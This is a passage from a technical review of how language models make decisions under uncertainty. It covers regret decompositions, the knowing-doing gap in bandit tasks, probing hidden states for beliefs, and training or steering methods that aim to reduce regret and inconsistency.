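| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.054 |

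Reasoning nearly eliminated the choice part for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but it seems to have doubled the belief part. This odd result probably comes from the benchmark. The true probability depends only on how many features a case has, and the prompt doesn't mention this. A player who knows the rule can use all 50 past cases with, say, two features, while one who looks only for cases with the same two features will find about five.

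Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the frequency among exact matches as the "true" probability (last column). By that standard, reasoning improved both models' beliefs. GPT-5.5's total regret with reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, so it was apparently counting exact matches and then choosing correctly. Five cases are weak evidence, and a good statistician would probably have pooled similar ones, but the model wasn't told that only the number of features mattered.

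The choice part is also ambiguous, because a model may hold one belief when it states a probability and another when it acts. To check this, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probabilities, without the evidence, and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, it chose the action that the probability implied every time, up from 98.4% when they asked for the belief and the action separately. Its small choice part therefore probably came from using different beliefs in the two conversations. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action 87.7% of the time even when given the probability, so it seems to have had difficulty applying the costs.

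Another check does not require the model to state a belief. As the penalty for a needless action rises relative to that for a missed one, a consistent player should switch from acting to not acting once. If it switches back, no single probability can justify all its choices. With five features, GPT-5.5 passed this test in every case with reasoning and in 84% of cases without it. Qwen 3.6 passed in 45% of cases.

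Separating mistaken beliefs from poor choices takes more care in a repeated task than in these single decisions. If a bandit player explores by pressing a button it believes to be slightly worse, the formulas above count that press as a poor choice. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) instead compares an agent's whole run with that of a computed player that updates its beliefs correctly and plans ahead, but sees only what the agent sees. A benchmark with access to the hidden facts would penalize the agent for things it couldn't have known.

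### The knowing-doing gap

Earlier work mostly counted how often models failed to act on correct reasoning, known as the *knowing-doing gap*, without measuring how much reward each failure lost. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in bandit tasks with the largest of their Gemma 2 models. They prompted the model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for each button and act on the scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest really had the highest UCB score.

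The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even then, the model pressed the highest-scoring button in only 21% of cases. In 58% of cases, it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The introduction to the same paper puts this figure at 64%.)

These two choices can differ only when the highest-scoring button is one the model has never pressed. Much of the gap is therefore the same greediness that appeared in Gemma 2's ordinary runs. The model also "knew" UCB's choice only in the sense that it followed the prompt's instructions to calculate it, which doesn't show that it expected exploring to increase its reward. Pressing a familiar button may even earn a higher reward in that round than UCB's choice.

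Smaller models may fail to identify the best option in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B. The model identified the best option in only 13.7% of rounds, and chose it in 41.6% of those. Random guessing would identify the best option a third of the time, so many of the replies probably contained no usable calculation.

Reasoning seems to narrow the gap outside bandits as well. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise when a task requires an external tool and then use it. It measures the gap as the percentage of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the gap fell from 42.6 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B to 2.0 for the reasoning version. A gap near zero can also mean that both kinds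 of mismatch are equally common, so it doesn't prove that judgement and action agree.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers another explanation for the gap. A model may know the right probabilities for its actions but be unable to choose randomly according to them. This inability could matter in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, or when a model tries to imitate Thompson sampling. The explanation can't account for Gemma 2's failure to follow UCB, because UCB selects one button without randomness.

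### Reading beliefs from hidden states

Asking a model what it believes can change how it reasons. In Akata and colleagues' experiments with the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between options, but it used the prediction only when the prompt asked for it before GPT-4 chose. Researchers therefore also look for beliefs in the model's internal representations.

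As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can record them. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts a fact from a hidden state h:

Prediction = Wh + b

Researchers fit the numbers W and b using games in which they know the fact, then test the formula on new games. The language model doesn't change. They keep the formula simple because a more powerful one could compute the fact itself instead of detecting an answer the model had already computed.

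Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simplified poker game, repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word. The researchers prompted the models to give only their move, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose.

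The researchers compared the probes' predictions with the models' own answers about five hidden facts, such as the opponent's card. The probes were more accurate for four of the facts, but not for the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they compared the hidden state with the model's representation of each possible word instead.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on many games with known answers, while the models had to answer without any examples. A probe might also just reconstruct the game record from the hidden state and compute the answer from that. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the record itself. It did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so for those facts the hidden states contain something the model has computed.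 It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, as expected, since counting past moves gives a good estimate.

#### Beliefs over many rounds

Beliefs should also change by the right amount after each round. In one of their prompts, the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28, and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds on type 1 by 0.28/0.63 = 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 0.72/0.37 = 1.95. In logarithms,

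Change in log odds = log(probability of the move for type 1 ÷ probability of the move for type 2)

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between the actual changes in the models' beliefs and the correct changes. The correlation for beliefs decoded by probes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in one game, and sooner in the other two. Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but by too little later on. The beliefs that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated after reasoning also became less consistent, but more slowly.

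This drift may do little harm in these games. After ten rounds against one of the two types above, the evidence typically favours the right type by about 13 to 1, so a weak response to the next move rarely changes the best action. Drift would matter more against an opponent who changes strategy partway through, but the opponents in this experiment never did.

#### Acting on decoded beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by responding optimally to their decoded beliefs. Doing so would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of 1,000 two-action games with random payoffs. For Llama, it would have provided 96.2% of the improvement possible with exact knowledge of the opponent's probabilities. Llama's actual play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play.

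The 95% figure is less serious than it sounds because it counts any gain, however small. It compares the best response with the probabilities that the model assigned to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 99% would still count as improvable. Llama's payoffs are better evidence of a serious loss.

Some of that loss can't have come from beliefs about the opponent. With payoffs drawn independently at random, half of the games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so A is a poor choice whatever the player believes.

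One cause of poor choices was Llama's preference for the option labelled A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower on average and varied widely. Llama preferred A even when the prompt listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made Llama's choices more balanced, but didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs.

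GPT-5.4 mini did much better. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, although this share rose to 28.1% with three actions. Reasoning mostly removed the letter preference in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The payoff comparison did not include either model, so it is unknown how much a current reasoning model loses by not acting on its stated beliefs.

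### Expected local regret in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b in a 9 × 9 grid, where the model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the model has the key, but none of its earlier moves.

The paper measures regret from the model's point of view. Let V(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s, and let E be the average over situations, weighted by how likely the model believes each one to be. The *expected local regret* of action a compares it with the best action in each situation:

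Expected local regret = E[maxₐ′ V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

A player who doesn't know the situation has to choose one action for all of them. The most such a player can expect is maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)]. Subtracting and adding this amount splits the regret in two:

Belief-action gap = maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Value of information = E[maxₐ′ V(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)]

The *belief-action gap* is the value a model loses by not choosing the best action given what it appears to believe. The value of information is how much the player could gain by learning the situation before choosing. Neither quantity can be negative.

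In the machine example, a model with a belief of 0.3 that leaves the machine on has an expected loss of 150. The best single action under that belief has an expected loss of 70, and with perfect information the model would lose nothing. Its expected local regret is therefore 150, the sum of a belief-action gap of 80 and a value of information of 70.

If the model instead believes 0.1 and leaves the machine on, its belief-action gap is 0 and its value of information is 50. Neither quantity includes the loss of 80 from having the wrong probability, because both are calculated from the model's own belief. A model that is certain of something false and acts on it therefore has an expected local regret of zero. Sun and colleagues' split differs mainly in that it measures every loss under the true probability.

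#### Before and after reasoning

To apply these formulas, the researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. They inferred the values from the model's own moves. If g is the value of the situation that a move leads to, they assumed that

P(move) is proportional to exp(g)

and looked for values that made the observed moves as likely as possible. These values describe what the model seems to prefer, which may not be the shortest route to the goal.

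The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the program made the model choose a move immediately, without any reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected local regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The belief-action gap fell by 43%, while the total fell by only 15% because the value of information rose. In situations that the probes hadn't seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but the total fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

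That conclusion depends heavily on the inferred values, which don't predict the model's moves well. In situations not used for fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among four directions. Many moves will look inconsistent with values that barely predict them, so some of the fall in the gap may only reflect the formula's better fit after reasoning. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two columns, so a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both.

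The apparent loss of precision is also doubtful. The probe found the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, although the grid was in the prompt throughout. The "after" probe reads the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the move, when the hidden states may mostly represent the chosen direction even if the model could still output its position correctly.

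Three individual moves show the problem more directly: the model walked into a wall but correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Badly estimated values can't explain these moves, but the researchers picked them from the model's failures, so the three cases can't show how common the problem is.

#### When the model settles on a move

The same paper tracks the decision as the model reasons. The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and had the model choose immediately. They define *commitment* as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changes.

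The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the preferred move changed six times on average. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave that move a probability above 0.9, it later changed its preference at least once in 8.9% of cases.

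Das and Dube found a median of 98% with a similar method in the prisoner's dilemma. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither figure should be taken as typical of language models.

At many of these points, the researchers also asked the model whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases was there an answer that became right or wrong at the same moment. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

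These results suggest that the model often changes its decision without learning anything new about its surroundings. But the six questions cover only part of the information needed to choose the best move, which also depends on walls further away. A model could answer all six correctly and still have a mistaken belief about which route leads to the goal, and this test would not detect it.

### Whether models use what a probe finds

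A probe can find information in a hidden state that doesn't affect the model's choice. Researchers usually test for an effect by editing the hidden state and checking whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the direction that their probe associated with a different opponent strategy. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The decoded belief therefore seems to have a small influence on the choice.

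Edits in the grid world had even less effect. Pushing the hidden state in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole hidden state for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence to the reasoning that called the second-favourite move correct had a much larger effect, making that move the favourite in 62.5% of cases when the model was most confident and in every case when it was least confident. The hidden-state edits targeted moves, so they don't test whether the model used its beliefs about its position.

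Sobotka and colleagues argue that their payoff result holds whether or not the model uses the decoded belief. Each part of the model begins by applying a linear formula to the hidden state, so information that a linear probe can find is easily available to the model. If the model could have earned more by using that information, it failed to do so. This is a fair way to measure wasted information, but calling that information a "belief" is a stretch. A simple formula applied to the game record estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, so the result partly means that the prompt contained enough information to play better. The paper's finding that models also fail to act on stated beliefs is stronger evidence of a belief-action gap, because the models produced those estimates themselves.

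Models can also choose well without a belief that a probe can find. In one version of the two-action game, the opponent's two possible types differed in their payoffs, and the model had to work out how each type would play. Neither the probes nor the models' own answers identified the type reliably, and some did little better than chance. Yet Llama made the best response to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 86% of the time, more often than when the prompt stated how each type would play. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type, which is a good way to play this game.

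## Training and prompting for lower regret

A short program can run UCB or Hedge on the numbers in a task's record without making errors caused by option names or long histories. Tests of any method for lowering a language model's regret should therefore include both that program and the model without the method as baselines. The program needs numbered options and payoffs, while a language model can also handle a task described in words. Lower regret is useful mainly if it carries over to tasks with new names, stories, run lengths and payoffs.

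### Regret as the training objective

Language models learn mostly by predicting existing text, so teaching one to decide in this way requires examples of correct decisions. Park and colleagues proposed *regret-loss*, which does without them. The trainer generates sequences of losses, lets the model choose its probabilities round by round, calculates the regret of the whole run, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Park and Ozdaglar write the objective as

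Training loss = E[h(regret over T rounds)]

where E is the average over the generated sequences and h is a convex function, such as h(x) = x².

The function h matters because Park and Ozdaglar's proof uses losses that are pure noise with a mean of zero. Every player then has an expected total loss of zero, so all players have the same expected regret, and minimising the plain average would not favour any of them. Squaring gives large regrets extra weight, which favours a player that does well on the same sequences as the best fixed action.

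The proofs concern a single *self-attention* layer, a much simplified version of the component that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. It reads past losses as numbers. With suitable parameters, it multiplies each action's total loss by −k and converts the results into probabilities:

P(a) is proportional to exp(−k × total loss of a so far)

This is Hedge, a form of follow-the-regularised-leader. Park and colleagues had already shown that regret-loss can lead such a layer to another form of that algorithm, but their proof needed an extra step after training to turn the output into a valid choice. Park and Ozdaglar make that conversion part of training. They prove that Hedge, with k roughly proportional to 1/√T, is a *stationary point* of the objective, where the gradient is zero and gradient-based training can stop. They don't prove that training will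 reach this point or that no other parameters do better.

Because k depends on the length of the training runs, the rule may not suit much longer ones. Suppose k is fixed and a loss of 1 alternates between two actions. Hedge splits its probability evenly in odd rounds and slightly favours the wrong action in even rounds, so it loses about k/4 more than either fixed action every two rounds, and its regret grows linearly. In Park and colleagues' experiments, small models trained with regret-loss kept regret sublinear on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed to do so, but those runs were short.

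Park and Ozdaglar's 2026 extension puts swap regret in the objective instead. It uses several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation with their own parameters, and follows an older algorithm by Blum and Mansour:

1. Head i proposes a probability qᵢ(j) for each action j, as a replacement for playing action i.
2. The player finds probabilities π that these replacements leave unchanged, so that πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ(j).
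3. Once the losses are known, head i updates its proposal using each loss multiplied by πᵢ.

If head 1 proposes probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 for the two actions, and head 2 proposes 0.4 and 0.6, the player chooses action 1 with probability 4/7, since 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.4 × 3/7 = 4/7. Head i's external regret compares its changing proposals with the best single replacement for action i. Because the average of the proposals, weighted by the player's action probabilities π, is π itself, the heads' losses add up to the player's loss. Their regrets therefore add up to the player's swap regret, which is low if each head's regret is low. Park and Ozdaglar again prove that this algorithm is a stationary point.

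### Fine-tuning on a model's own best runs

Regret-loss is difficult to apply to a language model because the model's choices come out as sampled words, so the trainer can't simply trace the effect of each parameter on regret. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, avoid this problem by selecting among finished runs. They use *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing model on new examples:

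1. The model plays each training task several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The trainer, who knows all the payoffs, calculates the regret of each run.
3. The trainer keeps the runs with the lowest regret for each task and fine-tunes the model to reproduce their text, including the reasoning.
4. The new model plays again, and the process repeats.

Park, Chen and colleagues contrast training for low regret with training on reward. The two are similar if the payoffs don't depend on the player's moves, because runs of the same task then have the same benchmark, and the run with the lowest regret also has the highest payoff.

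Selecting low-regret runs for training can also reward luck. A model gets the lowest regret in a bandit when it happens to press the best button first and never tries another. Each press in such a run repeats the last one, so a model that imitates it might learn to repeat itself. This could explain why the trained models in *When Greedy Wins* had lower regret but abandoned the best option more often. Park, Chen and colleagues don't report this problem, and suffix failures generally fell in their bandit tests.

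Gemma-2-9b was trained on 25-round tasks with three options and full-information feedback, then tested for 50 rounds. The table gives average regret, with the worst of the 50 runs in brackets.

| Rewards | Follow-the-regularised-leader | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 28.0 (50) | 20.6 (137) | 20.5 (93) |
| Uniform | 38.9 (55) | 28.5 (227) | 12.1 (122) |
| Sine trend | 12.3 (54) | 18.0 (187) | 13.3 (140) |

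After training, Gemma's average regret is lower than the algorithm's in two of the three rows. But its worst run still has about two to three times as much regret as the algorithm's, which matters because no-regret guarantees are about the worst case.

In bandits, the models were trained on bell-curve rewards and tested on a skewed distribution. Training lowered Gemma's regret growth exponent over 50 rounds from 0.76 to 0.68, compared with 0.61 for UCB. It lowered Qwen3-8B's over 100 rounds from 0.69 to 0.59, compared with 0.58 for UCB. However, the evidence that the gain survives a new reward distribution is weak, because a test comparing final regret before and after training gave a p-value of 0.28 for both models. Qwen's worst run after training had a regret of 187, compared with 55 for UCB's worst run.

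Park, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on tasks with realistic stories, and report that the improvement carried over to different stories, run lengths and numbers of options. In one marketing example, print advertising earns a high reward in round 95. The original model then lowers its probability of choosing print from 0.89 to 0.84 to keep exploring, while the trained model raises it from 0.89 to 0.94. These are selected examples, but the original model's response shows the kind of late exploration that keeps regret growing.

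### Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

*Reinforcement learning* makes replies more likely if good rewards follow them and less likely if bad ones do. Schmied and colleagues applied it to the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and a choice of button, and received a penalty of 5 for an invalid answer. The trainer credited each reply with the rewards from that round onward, so trying a new button could get credit for later rewards.

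Training lowered regret for both models on bandits they hadn't seen. The smaller model tried 12% more of the ten buttons, although its exploration fell at first. It also copied the most frequent button in the prompt less often. When the prompt contained up to ten repetitions of one button, the copying rate fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions.

An extra reward of 1 for each untried button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and reduced regret further. Making the player try every button once at the start also improved performance a lot. This is the first step of UCB, and a program can do it without training.

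Without written reasoning, the trained 2-billion-parameter model did only about as well as the untrained model with reasoning. It matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model when its reasoning budget was doubled. In noughts and crosses, the same training method raised the small model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, the failure to act on correct reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that training increases exploration. They measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train, and their main results don't include the same measurement for a trained model.

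Schmied and colleagues do include UCB in their comparison, and they acknowledge that the trained models still explore less well than bandit algorithms. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models had less regret than UCB after 50 rounds, but UCB spends the first 20 rounds trying each button. The researchers tested the models on the same general kind of bandit used in training, and left transfer to new numbers of buttons and shifted rewards to future work.

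### Imitating an exploration algorithm

A trainer can teach a model to explore by having it imitate a good algorithm, instead of waiting for it to discover exploration itself. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 32,000 UCB runs, and its regret came close to UCB's, whether or not the examples included reasoning. On the training task itself, the fine-tuned model only reproduces what UCB already does in a few lines of code.

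Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, tested how far such imitation transfers. They used 16 ordinary bandits and two film recommendation tasks, in which the best choice also depends on the user. They tried three ways of giving a model the algorithm's knowledge:

- **Scores in the prompt:** a program calculates each option's estimated reward and exploration bonus, so the model only has to add the two and choose the largest total.
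- **Examples in the prompt:** the model reads five complete runs by the algorithm.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the record so far.

The third method trains the model to minimise the average of −log P(algorithm's action | record). Nie and colleagues ran each player 30 times per task and compared every pair of players. A player's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons in which it earned a significantly higher total reward. The table gives the best result for each method.

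| Player | Ordinary bandits | Film tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, list of past rounds | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Flash, scores in the prompt | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Flash, examples in the prompt | 50.2% | 60.7% |
| Flash, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained, best prompt | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| The algorithm in code | 90.6% | 96.4% |

After fine-tuning, the smaller Gemini model outperformed the larger one, but the algorithm still won more often. The fine-tuned model's 89.3% win rate on the film tasks also depended on a program that calculated the scores in every round. Without those scores, its win rate was 28.6%. A program that has the scores can also add them and choose the largest total, so there is little reason to use a model for this last step.

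Including scores in the prompt didn't ensure good choices either. Over the first 1,000 rounds of ordinary bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, Flash with these scores chose the best option in only 16.8% of rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB. Random choice would average 12.5%, since half of these tasks have five options and half have 20.

Imitation transferred to other tasks. Flash reached 65.6% after training on only one kind of bandit, with 20 items of clothing and rewards of 0 or 1. The test set also included five-option tasks, videos with meaningless names and normally distributed rewards. Training on an easy five-option task also raised the win rate on hard 20-option tasks from 34.0% to 48.4%.

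The test set includes a change of reward scale, although Nie and colleagues present it as a change in difficulty. In their normally distributed bandits, the options' means and the noise around them have the same spread, either 1 or 3. Tripling both is equivalent to tripling every reward. The overall win rate combines all 16 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gain was as large at both scales. It also counts how often a player wins, not by how much, so it can't be converted into regret.

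The form of the examples also affects the win rate. Fine-tuning on full lists of rounds gave 65.6%, while fine-tuning on a condensed record gave 28.3%, about the same as no training. For examples in the prompt, the condensed record was better, at 50.2% against 27.5% for full lists. Examples in the prompt lowered the larger model's win rate.

### Changing how the model picks an action

*DORA Explorer*, by Gurjar and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how a program selects from its suggestions. Raising the temperature makes individual words more random, but the model may only phrase the same action differently. DORA instead asks for a list of possible actions, removes those the model has already tried in the same situation, and gives each of the others a score:

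Score = α × (average log-probability of its tokens) − (1 − α) × (variance of those log-probabilities)

The program rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1, then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is 0, all candidates are equally likely. When λ is 40, an action that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 55 times as likely to be picked. In the bandit version, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run, so the player explores at first and increasingly favours high-scoring actions.

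With DORA, Llama-3.1 8B had an average regret of 28.7 over 500 rounds, compared with 87 to 90 at ordinary temperatures and 37.2 when the temperature was lowered gradually from 2 to 0. DORA had no suffix failures in 20 runs and chose the best option 70% of the time. Thompson sampling did slightly better, with a regret of 25.7, and UCB did clearly better, with 17.6.

Gurjar and colleagues report similar results with other run lengths, numbers of options and reward distributions. However, the rising schedule can only be set if the run length is known in advance. The score also measures how likely the model is to name an action, not how much the action has earned. A model biased towards an option called "Highest Reward" could therefore still favour it late in the run, when λ is high. Testing DORA with misleading option names would show whether early exploration is enough to prevent this.

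DORA makes more sense for tasks without a fixed list of options, which a standard bandit algorithm needs. In text adventures, a second version lets the model decide at each step whether to explore and how much. In one set of games, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 45.5% with this version, up from 31.4% with a common prompting method that alternates reasoning and acting. DORA needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

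### Training for coherent decisions

None of these methods directly teaches a model to make the same choice when only the wording changes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, train models to do this in single decisions with two possible errors, like the decision about the faulty machine. If an unnecessary action costs c₁ and a missed one costs c₂, the model should act when the probability of the event is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

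The trainer first asks the model five times for the probability, without mentioning costs, and averages the answers. The trainer then adds costs and a story, and fine-tunes the model to repeat its own average and choose the action that follows from it. This keeps the model's probability estimate steady but doesn't correct it, so the training targets only poor choices, not mistaken beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with eight ways of presenting the costs, including insurance, betting and trading. Before training, the models contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions when they answered immediately. Training reduced this error for every model, and the improvement carried over almost fully to new subject areas.

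Trained models did worse when the costs were presented in new ways. When training left out a whole class of presentations, such as both betting and trading, models that answered immediately still made errors in 16% to 43% of those decisions. Models trained to write out the calculation usually did better, and the three strongest had error rates below 2% on familiar presentations. But on an unfamiliar class, three of the six models trained this way did worse than their untrained versions prompted to reason step by step.

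A calculator could apply the threshold perfectly given the probability and the two costs. The language model is needed to find the costs in the story, and the training transfers least well to this step. Yamin and colleagues divide the work between two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether any cost is missing, and the second makes the decision if the information is complete. This combination was the most accurate system for five of the six base models, and was fully correct in 88% to 99% of cases for those five. Passing the costs to ordinary code instead would show how much of the remaining error comes from reading and how much from arithmetic.

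These error rates measure how often contradictions occur, not how much reward is lost because of them, so they don't measure regret. A perfectly coherent model can still have high regret if its probabilities are wrong.

### Steering a model against framing

*VALIGN*, the method that Hwang and colleagues published in May 2026, edits a model's hidden states while it reads the prompt. It has three parts. A system instruction tells the model to rely on its core values and not on how the situation is presented. The program then adds a direction v, taken from the model's hidden state when asked which values guide its decisions. Finally, it removes four directions u₁ to u₄ along which earlier changes in vividness and time frame had moved the hidden state h:

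New h = (h + αv) − Σᵢ [(h + αv) · uᵢ]uᵢ

Here the dot product measures how far the hidden state points in direction uᵢ. The table shows how often rewording changed the decision.

| Model | No treatment | Told to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

The rates in the prompting result are close to the 50% that independent coin tosses would produce. Something other than sensitivity to framing may have made these answers unstable, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for objectivity generally backfires.

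VALIGN seems to make the Llama model's decisions more stable in general, so its effect may not be specific to framing either. A plain paraphrase changed about 20% of the untreated model's decisions, while slanted wording changed only 13.2% after treatment. The full effect requires all three parts of the method. When the four directions were not removed, the time frame changed 45.6% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2% without any treatment.

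Hwang and colleagues report that the method also works on larger models and on combinations of several kinds of wording. But the choices have no payoffs, so there is no regret to measure and no algorithm to compare with. A model could also be unaffected by wording and still often be wrong, for example if it always ruled for the petitioner in a legal case.

### Lower regret and worse joint results

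Training each player for low regret can leave all of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with low external or swap regret must defect nearly all the time. With the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 that cooperated earned 8 points each per round, and successful regret training would reduce that to 5.

The choice between regret and reward as a training signal also matters when the opponent reacts to the model's moves. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection has less external regret than constant cooperation but earns less. Training on the runs with the lowest external regret would therefore teach the model to defect, while training on the runs with the highest reward would teach it to cooperate. This conflict doesn't arise in Park, Chen and colleagues' experiments, which don't include games. A trainer could avoid it by using policy regret, but that requires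 rerunning the opponent against each alternative strategy.

Low regret also doesn't determine which of several equilibria the players reach. A trainer who wants players to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes has to reward that separately, for example by adding the lower of the two players' payoffs to the objective.
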